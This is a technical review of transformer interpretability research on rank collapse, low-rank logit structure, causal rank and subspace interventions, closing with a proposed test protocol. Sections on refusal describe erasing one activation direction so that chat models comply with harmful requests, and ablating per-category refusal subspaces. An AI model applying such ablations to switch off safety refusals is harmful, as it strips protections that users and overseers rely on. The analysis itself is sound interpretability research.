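*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) showed how rank collapse at the start of training can prevent a model from learning where to attend. If all tokens have the same value vector, any weighted average of their value vectors is that same vector. Changing the queries or keys then has no effect on the output, so their gradients are zero.

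Their proof assumes that each token initially attends equally to all tokens. This becomes exact for random weights as the head dimension goes to infinity, and simulations with about 512 dimensions gave similar results. With further simplifications, they calculated how the gradients depend on the average correlation $\rho$ between $n$ tokens:

$$\text{squared gradient for queries} \propto (1-\rho)^2, \qquad \text{squared gradient for values} \propto 1 + \rho(n-1)$$

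With 100 tokens, raising the correlation between them from 0 to 0.9 reduces the squared gradient for queries to 1% of its former value and increases the squared gradient for values about 90-fold. Training can therefore slow down well before the tokens become identical.

Skip connections don't fully solve this problem. In the simplified model with skip connections, 100 uncorrelated tokens of equal length reach an average correlation of 0.39 after 6 layers and 0.98 after 12. Dividing each layer's output by the square root of the number of layers before adding it keeps the correlation after 12 layers to about 0.02. These calculations leave out layer normalisation and treat MLPs as linear. In simulations that included normalisation, applying it before each layer seemed to slow the rise in correlation.

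The group tested two modified models on German-to-English translation, training them with stochastic gradient descent, which usually works poorly for transformers. A standard six-layer model trained this way scored 31.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Removing layer normalisation and scaling the layer outputs raised the score to 32.8. Also rescaling the attention scores to control the query and key gradients raised it to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 of a standard model trained with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. These results support the theory's account of training, although the first modification combined two changes.

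### Exact rank and similar tokens

Cirrincione's *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (April 2026) argued that skip connections are generally enough to prevent rank collapse and that MLPs are instead needed to create nonlinear features. Its main theorem states that, in attention with skip connections but no MLPs, adding the attention output raises the rank of almost every input whose rank is below the maximum.

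One problem is that "almost every" makes the statement weak here. It allows exceptions of measure zero, and inputs below the maximum rank already form a set of measure zero, so the statement could fail for all of them. It clearly fails for some. If all tokens are identical, attention gives them identical outputs, and adding these to the inputs leaves the tokens identical.

The theorem also concerns exact rank, which ignores how small the differences between tokens are. Adding tiny random numbers to a matrix of identical rows almost certainly gives it full rank, but its effective rank stays close to 1. Even if skip connections always preserved exact rank, tokens could still become so similar that the queries and keys receive too little gradient. Cirrincione's argument therefore doesn't conflict with what Noci and colleagues found.

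Tokens can also be very similar in a trained model. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) trained a 350-million-parameter GPT-2 model and measured the cosine similarity between tokens in layers 12 and 24. The most common value in both layers was about 1. They then trained a version in which each layer's attention scores include a running average of scores from earlier layers. Its tokens were much less similar, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 19.61, compared with 20.85 for the original model.

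Masumura and Taki attribute the improvement largely to the reduced collapse. But they trained the second model from scratch with a different kind of attention, so reusing scores may have helped for another reason. Cosine similarity can also be high because tokens share a large vector, even if they haven't lost their differences, as in the earlier example with 20 tokens. Kobyzev and colleagues also report less rank collapse and higher benchmark scores after changing how a model computes attention, but they too trained new models, so their result has the same limitation.

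All of this work supports the claim that rank can affect how well a transformer learns, but it doesn't establish whether a trained transformer computes with a low-rank representation. A model might need varied token representations early in training to learn where to attend, and later rely on only a few dimensions for a particular task. Or it might have learned from the small differences between nearly identical token representations. Comparing models trained with different architectures can't distinguish these possibilities, because changing the architecture changes how the whole network develops.

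### Low-rank structure in the logits

The unembedding computes next-token logits from the final residual-stream vector, so a matrix of these logits across contexts has a rank no higher than the width of the residual stream, even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for low rank that this limit doesn't explain.

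A larger table can have a row for each prompt and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and continuation, minus the average over the vocabulary. The size of the model's final vector limits the rank of the single-token table, but that limit doesn't apply to the larger table. For example, a model's final vector could be a single number, equal to 1 if the continuation repeats the prompt and 0 otherwise. Its single-token table has rank 1, but the larger table has rank 1,000 if the same 1,000 different texts serve as both prompts and continuations.

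Golowich and colleagues tested five language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including one that isn't a transformer. For the main measurements they used about 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. The $i$-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ slightly above 0.5 in most cases and 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. For an untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, $\alpha$ was only 0.374, which is evidence that training produces the structure.

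If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of dimensions can approximate the table to a given accuracy however large the table becomes, whereas below 0.5 the required number grows in proportion to the table. But the fitted exponent of 0.536 is so close to this threshold that the guarantee means little in practice. If the power law held exactly, the relative error of the best rank-$r$ approximation would fall as $r^{-0.036}$, and halving it would take more than 200 million times as many dimensions. The fitted exponent also tended to fall slightly as the tables grew, so extrapolating to all possible texts is risky. The stronger evidence is that a low-rank table's predictions got closer to the model's as its rank increased, at a similar rate for tables of different sizes.

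They then used the structure to generate text, which tests it more severely than measuring the rank. Because the table has approximately low rank, the row for one prompt should be close to a weighted sum of other rows. Their procedure, Lingen, works as follows:

1. Choose a target prompt and 40,000 other prompts. Use regression to find weights $v_h$ for which the weighted sum of the other prompts' logits matches the target's logits over 10,000 continuations.
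2. To generate each new token, append the text generated so far to each of the other prompts and run the model on all of them.
3. Add up the resulting logits with the weights $v_h$, apply a softmax and sample the next token.

The regression in the first step uses the target prompt's logits, but the model doesn't see that prompt during generation. Golowich and colleagues tested Lingen on 50 target prompts, generating 15 tokens at a time with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They compared the next-token probabilities with those the model gives when it does see the target. Lingen came closer to these than an earlier checkpoint of the model, the model limited to its last five tokens, or a version of Lingen that fitted the weights using only the first next token. That version did well on the first token but got worse afterwards, so the weights had to reflect longer continuations.

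Shuffling the tokens of the other prompts and of the continuations used to find the weights turned both into nonsense. The procedure still worked, though less accurately, and beat all three comparisons. For a target about a radio station in Oklahoma, one generated text continued with the station's owners. In a separate comparison, the linear relationships between prompts were also similar across different trained models.

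These results show that the low-rank structure extends beyond one set of texts, since predictions based on it hold for new continuations. But the procedure uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and at every step the model processes thousands of complete prompts as usual. The results therefore don't show that any layer stores a text as a short list of numbers.

Golowich and colleagues also describe a simple model that would store it that way. It keeps a state $x_t$ of $d$ numbers, draws the next token $z_t$ from a softmax of that state, and then multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position:

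$$z_t \sim \text{softmax}(B_t x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}$$

They prove that this model can reproduce a language model's output probabilities exactly if and only if the larger table has rank at most $d$ for every point at which the text can be split into prompt and continuation. They also give an efficient algorithm that learns an approximate copy of such a model by requesting logits for chosen texts. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do this from sampled text alone.

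Golowich and colleagues' theorems require the rank to be exactly low, but the ranks they measured are only approximately low, and they leave that case open. The equivalence also concerns only output probabilities, so a transformer could match the simple model on every text and still compute its answers with attention heads and MLPs that keep no state like the simple model's.

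## What a rank finding must show to count as part of the computation

Suppose a layer's activations have four independent coordinates with variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1, and the model answers "yes" whenever the second coordinate is positive. The effective rank is about 1.18, so the layer looks almost one-dimensional. Projecting each activation onto the first coordinate keeps 97% of the variance, but the model then answers "no" every time. The model's answers all stay the same if only the second coordinate is kept, even though this discards 99% of the variance.

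In this example, the effective rank is close to the number of dimensions the model uses, but the dimension with the most variance is not the one it uses. The two numbers can also differ, as in the earlier case where the next layer reads only the three small directions. The more relevant quantity is the causal rank (1 in this example), which is the smallest number of dimensions through which an intervention reaches its full effect on a stated behaviour.

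### Three claims about low rank

A report of low rank in a model can support three different claims:

- **The number claim:** the rank itself affects behaviour, so changing how many dimensions the activations occupy would change what the model does.
- **The subspace claim:** the behaviour depends on the particular directions that the researchers found.
- **The by-product claim:** the low rank follows from something else, such as the architecture, the prompts or the algorithm the model has learned, and has no effect of its own.

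The subspace and by-product claims can both be true. In the example, dividing the first coordinate by 10 raises the effective rank from 1.18 to about 4 without changing any answer. Deleting the second coordinate instead lowers the effective rank only to 1.12 but destroys the behaviour. The number claim is therefore false, although the model depends on a one-dimensional subspace.

An attention head's value and output matrices affect the model's output only through their product, $W_V W_O$. Multiplying one of the 64 value coordinates by 1,000 and dividing the matching row of $W_O$ by 1,000 usually reduces the effective rank of the value vectors to nearly 1, but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The effective rank of the value vectors therefore can't by itself affect the trained model's behaviour, though it might affect further training.

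### Whether refitting finds the same subspace

A subspace claim needs a subspace that researchers can find again with different data. If $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit bases for two subspaces of $k$ dimensions, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\,\|A^\top B\|_F^2$$

where the double bars with $F$ mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5, while random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space average $k/d$.

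In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in five categories, such as copyright and deception. They gave a model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and took the difference between the two activations at the last token. The top two principal components of a category's differences formed its subspace. Before comparing categories, they removed two directions that tracked the overall choice between refusing and complying.

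Refitting these subspaces on resampled prompts gave a mean overlap of 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. The paper calls the subspaces highly reproducible because these overlaps are far above chance, which is around 0.0005. But two planes that share only one direction would score higher than 0.33. In Llama and Mistral, different categories also overlapped about as much as refits of the same category did (0.67 and 0.33, averaged over the last 12 layers). The overlaps therefore don't establish that each category has a stable subspace of its own.

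The number of dimensions can also be more stable than the subspace. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate activations for correct and incorrect answers in 11 models. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a correct answer ranks above an incorrect one. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the best probes used 2 to 8 dimensions. They repeated the search for Qwen2-7B on four datasets, where AUC peaked at 12, 3, 5 and 2 dimensions.

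However, a direction fitted to one dataset often failed on another. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers, where guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher. The cosine similarity between the two datasets' directions was only 0.08. Training on several datasets together improved transfer to other question sets in the larger, instruction-tuned models, so the datasets may share some structure. But finding a small number of dimensions on every dataset didn't show that the dimensions were the same.

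### Removal and the matched random control

To test whether a model depends on a subspace with basis $B$, researchers can remove the activation's component in that subspace, replacing $h$ with $h - BB^\top h$. Sharma and colleagues did this for each category and measured the change in the log-odds of the model writing "REFUSE" rather than "COMPLY". They compared the result with the effect of removing random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer.

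| Model | Effect on the same category | Average effect on other categories | Random subspace | Ratio to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 319 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 198 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 147 |

A change of 4.06 multiplies the odds by about 58, while a change of 0.013 multiplies them by 1.01. The ratios are averages over the last 12 layers. In Mistral, the ratios for individual layers range from 11 to 366. An appendix gives the overall range as 24 to 319, but the averages in the table support 147 to 319.

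As in amnesic probing, the control matched the number of dimensions but not the size of the change, so these ratios probably exaggerate how special the directions are. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random plane contains on average 0.05% of an activation's squared length. If the learned plane contained 10%, removing it would move the activation about 14 times as far as removing a random plane. The effect could then be larger by the same factor even if the model were equally sensitive to all directions.

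A matched random control applies the same intervention to a random subspace of equal dimension and changes the activation by the same amount. One can replace $BB^\top h$ with a random vector of the same length. Such a vector may produce an abnormal activation, so a second control could use random subspaces drawn from the directions in which activations normally vary most. If intervening on the learned subspace does much more damage than either control, that would be good evidence for the subspace claim.

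Removing the subspace for one category affected the other categories almost as much. The subspaces Sharma and colleagues used for these interventions still contained the general choice between refusing and complying, so disrupting that choice may account for much of the effect. The results support a claim about refusal in general more than a claim that the model handles copyright requests in two dimensions of their own.

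### One refusal direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that erasing one direction from the residual stream made chat models comply with harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results are strong evidence that the direction can control refusal, but they don't show that refusal has only one dimension.

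Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two signals exceeds 1.5. One signal is 1 for a dangerous topic, and the other is 1 for a request to act on it. When both are present, erasing either one lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and stops the refusal. Adding 2 to either signal makes the model refuse a harmless request. The direction carrying either signal would therefore pass both the erasure and addition tests, although the model uses two directions.

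Later work describes refusal with more dimensions. Zhao and colleagues argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from the decision to refuse it. Sharma and colleagues found that one direction per category was insufficient. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, they varied the dimension of the subspace they removed:

| Dimensions removed | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories | Ratio |
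|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

The effect on the same category stopped growing at two dimensions, while the damage to the others kept growing. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' result because the two groups tested different directions. Arditi and colleagues used the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues compared two instructions for the same request and subtracted the average difference before computing principal components. Their first component therefore describes variation around that average, so its weak effect is little evidence of how well the average difference would have worked.

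### Sufficiency and a sweep over dimensions

Researchers can test whether a subspace is sufficient by changing only that subspace and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Repeating this with 1, 2, 3 or more dimensions gives an estimate of the causal rank.

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this with sentences in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. They used distributed alignment search to learn a subspace that selects which context the model reads the colour from. The table shows the share of held-out items on which a swap produced the predicted colour in Qwen2.5-3B. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the share of the gap between the random control and 100% that each swap closed.

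| Subspace | Predicted colour | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 dimension | 58.3% | 0% |
| Difference between the two averages, 1 dimension | 58.3% | 0% |
| Learned, 1 dimension | 88.3% | 72% |
| Learned, 2 dimensions | 96.7% | 92% |
| Learned, 4 or more dimensions | 100% | 100% |

Without the control, the difference between averages might seem to work in more than half of cases. Steele and colleagues attribute the high baseline to the alternative colour leaking through almost any direction. A single learned dimension did better, averaging 96% over repeated runs, and scored 100% in models from the Pythia and Falcon3 families. The causal rank for this swap is therefore between 1 and 4, depending on the model. The random control in the table has only one dimension, but a complete sweep would need one at each size.

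A low causal rank is less surprising when the behaviour has few possible outcomes. Near the output, three logit differences determine which of four colours gets the highest score, so three dimensions may be enough to set the answer, however the model reached it. The swap in Qwen took place at layer 34 of 36, so the learned subspace might encode the chosen colour rather than the choice of context. The one-dimensional results from Pythia and Falcon3 make this less likely for those models, because a single dimension suits a switch between two contexts better than a code for four colours.

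Steele and colleagues also trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it to others, such as beliefs and past events. They scored transfer on a scale where 0 was the result for a random subspace of the same size and 1 was the result on the original kind of context. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3, all above the 0.7 threshold they had set in advance for a shared mechanism, but some individual runs on Qwen and Falcon3 fell below it. Strong effects on other contexts support their claim that the mechanism is general, whereas similar effects in the refusal experiments counted against a claim that the subspaces were specific.

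### When a low-rank replacement works

Instead of changing activations, researchers can replace a weight matrix with a low-rank version and check whether the model still works. If it does, the low-rank matrix is sufficient for the test inputs, but the original matrix may work differently. Suppose the original is the 4 × 4 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and the test inputs vary only in their first coordinate. A matrix that keeps only that coordinate gives the same outputs once we add back the constant values of the other three. This matrix has rank 1, while the original has rank 4, and their outputs differ when an input varies in another coordinate.

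A replacement that improves a model is weak evidence that the original had a low causal rank. In *The Truth is in There*, Pratyusha Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) replaced individual weight matrices with low-rank approximations, a method they called LASER. For some matrices in later layers, this raised accuracy on factual questions. Deleting the small singular directions changed the model's answers, so the original must have been using those directions, even though they made its answers worse. To support a claim of low causal rank, a replacement has to reproduce the original's errors as well as its correct answers.

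### Finding a component that reads the subspace

The subspace claim is stronger if researchers can identify what uses the subspace. Steele and colleagues found a few late attention heads that write the competing colours towards the output. In Qwen these heads are in layers 31 to 33, so they can't respond to the swap at layer 34. In Falcon3 they are in layers 19 to 21, after the swap at layer 13, so they could read the subspace. But the attribution method doesn't establish whether they do, because it measures what the heads write.

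One can get a first indication from the weights. If $W$ is the matrix through which a component reads the residual stream, then

$$\frac{\|B^\top W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_F^2}$$

is the subspace's share of the matrix's squared size. For a random plane in 2,000 dimensions, the expected share is 0.1%. A much larger share suggests that the component reads the subspace, but it may still make no difference to the answer.

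Path patching can directly test whether a candidate component carries the effect of changing a subspace. Researchers change the subspace only in that component's input, then everywhere except there. If the component carries the effect, the first change should produce nearly all of it and the second should produce little. Makelov and colleagues partly met this standard when they compared their direction in the residual stream with the one that the name movers read. Without such evidence, a successful swap might work through a dormant pathway.

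### Changing the rank and nothing else

To test the number claim, researchers have to change the rank without changing anything else that matters. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, shows how hard this is. During training, information about errors in the logits returns to earlier layers through the unembedding, which limits that information to the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Godey and Artzi had argued that this limit harms training, and part of their evidence was that models with a lower-rank unembedding learned less well.

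Lowering the unembedding's rank also limits which predictions the model can make. Murugan separated the two effects by reducing only the rank of the gradient sent back to the earlier layers and rescaling that gradient to its usual size. The predictions and the unembedding's own updates were left unchanged. In a model with 2.26 million parameters and a hidden width of 96, halving the gradient's rank raised the loss by 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.101). Halving the rank of the unembedding itself raised it by 0.180 (0.155 to 0.204). The gradient's rank alone therefore can't explain most of the second increase.

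The smaller effect is also less certain, because its interval includes zero without the run that Murugan used to choose the learning rates. Halving the rank also removed particular directions, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the number claim from the subspace claim. Keeping different sets of 48 directions would help separate them. The result concerns how a model learns, not what a trained model does on a prompt.

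Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, reduced the rank of token representations in language models with 9 to 11 million parameters by gradually weakening the skip connections to 2% of their normal strength. By the end, the representations differed almost entirely along one direction. The loss was 1.7 to 1.9 nats higher than in healthy networks, close to that of a model that predicts tokens only from how often each one occurs.

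Gradually restoring the skip connections recovered the rank in all 18 networks. But in every network whose rank recovered after some form of restoration, the loss was still 0.21 to 0.56 nats too high at the end of the experiment. A recovered rank therefore didn't mean that the network had recovered its ability to predict text, though part of the gap in loss may be due to lost training time.

We can't tell from this experiment how much of the original damage was due to low rank, because skip connections also carry each token's representation forward and the gradients back. Hofmann and Mäder intervened more directly by adding terms to the training loss that reward a higher rank. None of these terms restored the rank in the last layer, so we don't know whether raising it alone would have lowered the loss.

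### Why the tests are not interchangeable

Cho and colleagues ran three kinds of intervention on the subspace for correct answers. They caution that steering and erasure don't bound the number of dimensions the model uses, and they base their claim about that number only on distributed alignment search. The tests also differ in whether they involve the model's behaviour.

| Test | What they changed | What they measured | Result |
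|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations while the model wrote an answer | Share of wrong answers | From 61% to 52% in Qwen2-7B |
| Erasure | Stored activations | AUC of a probe | From 0.77–0.94 to about 0.5 |
| Distributed alignment search | Stored activations | Predictions of a classifier | Best AUC with 1 to 5 dimensions |

Only the steering experiment measured the model's output. The error rate differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest push away from correct answers and the strongest push towards them, while random and perpendicular directions of the same size changed it by less than 1 point. Across six models, the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. The scoring was crude, since an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the listed correct answers than with the incorrect ones. The controls still make this reasonable evidence that the direction affects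 what the model writes.

The erasure result shows that a probe needs the direction, but not that the model does. After another erasure method removed 32 directions, probes still scored between 0.58 and 0.75. This suggests that some of the information extends beyond the small subspace.

In the search over dimensions, swapping part of a stored activation had to flip a classifier's prediction. The language model never processed the changed activation, so the limit of five dimensions applies to the classifier. Even for the classifier, the best number of dimensions is uncertain. In Llama-3.2-3B, the AUC was 0.943 with one dimension, 0.944 with three and 0.943 with 16. In all five models tested, one dimension came within about 0.01 of the best result. To estimate the language model's causal rank, Cho and colleagues would have to insert the swapped activations into the running model and measure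 its answers for each number of dimensions.

### Estimating the causal rank of a whole layer

The causal rank of one behaviour is different from the number of dimensions that affect the output in general. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, define the second quantity using gradients. If $J(x)$ contains the sensitivity of every logit to every coordinate of a layer's activation on input $x$, the causal dimensionality is

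$$\kappa = \text{effective rank of } \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]$$

The definition avoids the problem in the opening example. If the output is the second coordinate, only that coordinate has a nonzero sensitivity, so $\kappa$ is 1 no matter how much the first coordinate varies. However, $\kappa$ also counts directions that could affect the output but never vary in practice.

Calculating this matrix exactly would take too long for a large model, so Sarkar and Deka estimated $\kappa$ from sparse autoencoders. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, they counted the features whose attribution score exceeded a fixed threshold. The count rose from 328 in a dictionary of 16,384 features to 1,427 in one of about a million. They fitted a curve that levels off and took its limit, 1,990, as the estimate. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so this estimate would mean the model uses most of them on ordinary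 text.

The estimate is too uncertain to support that conclusion. The fit used four points to determine two parameters, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 4,225. A second method gives an interval of 545 to 5,130. Both intervals extend beyond 2,304, the largest value that Sarkar and Deka prove possible. They describe the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Counting features is also an indirect way to measure rank. Five features can share two dimensions, as in the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, so there can be more important features than dimensions. The scores correlated strongly with exact activation patching (0.84) but only weakly with the effects of setting features to zero (0.36) or to their mean (0.19).

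Sarkar and Deka also report that Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B each have exactly 328 causally active features. They acknowledge that their calibration forces this result, because they set each model's threshold so that 2% of its 16,384 features, or 328, would pass. When they applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller one, 336 features passed. This suggests that the scores are distributed similarly in both models, but it doesn't show that the two models use the same number of dimensions.

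$\kappa$ could be high even if individual behaviours had low causal ranks. If 1,000 yes-or-no decisions each depended on a different direction, each would have a causal rank of 1, and the layer as a whole would use 1,000 dimensions. Researchers therefore have to state which behaviour a rank claim concerns.

### A low rank that an algorithm explains

The best example of a rank finding that researchers have connected to a computation comes from a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113 (adding them and taking the remainder after division by 113). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the network represents numbers as positions on circles. For an answer $c$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$, its logit is approximately a weighted sum of terms of the form

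$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) = \cos\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\cos(w_k c) + \sin\big(w_k(a+b)\big)\sin(w_k c)$$

where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Each term is largest when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency alone separates the answers poorly, because some wrong answer always has a cosine of 0.998. Adding several frequencies helps because their near misses fall on different answers.

The right-hand side also explains the rank, because each frequency needs one dimension for the cosine and one for the sine. The network used five frequencies, so the matrix from its MLP neurons to the logits should have a rank of about 10, and its directions should be sines and cosines of those frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found both the predicted rank and the predicted directions. They also found that removing the five frequencies from the logits destroyed the network's performance, while removing all the others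 did no harm.

The algorithm predicts the number of dimensions and their directions, and the ablations confirm that the behaviour depends on them. The rank is still a by-product, since a network with six frequencies could solve the same task with a rank of about 12. It is informative because the researchers know what produced it. An account this complete is much easier to obtain for a small network with one mathematical task than for a language model.

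### A test protocol

The protocol below combines these studies with the earlier work on interventions, and is not an agreed standard. Before starting, researchers should choose the behaviour, the prompts, the rank formula and the size of effect that counts as success. Steps 2 to 5 test the subspace claim, and step 6 is needed only for the number claim. A failure at step 3 may also mean a backup component has taken over, so researchers should check for self-repair before rejecting the claim.

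| Step | Test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule out simple causes | Measure the rank in an untrained model, on more varied prompts, and after removing the mean and rescaling large coordinates | The untrained model has the same low rank, or the rank rises sharply after the other changes. The finding is then no evidence of a learned low-rank structure, though a subspace may still matter. |
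| 2. Refit | Find the subspace again with new prompts and other datasets | The subspace overlaps with its own refits no more than with subspaces for other behaviours. |
| 3. Remove | Remove the subspace from the running model, and compare with random changes of equal dimension and size | The random changes do as much damage. If the claim is that the subspace is specific to one behaviour, equal damage to other behaviours also refutes it. |
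| 4. Keep or swap | Change or preserve only the subspace, and repeat with more dimensions and a control at each size | The learned subspace does no better than its controls. A claim of causal rank $k$ fails if the effect keeps growing well beyond $k$ dimensions. |
| 5. Find the reader | Change the subspace only in the input to a proposed later component, then everywhere except there | The effect disappears in the first case and remains in the second. This refutes the proposed reader, though another component may read the subspace. |
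| 6. Change the number | Change the rank while preserving the information that later components read | The behaviour stays the same. The number claim is then false, but the subspace claim may still be true. |
| 7. Test the scope | Repeat the interventions on new wordings and on the model's own free-form answers | The effect disappears. The claim then applies only to the original prompts or measure. |
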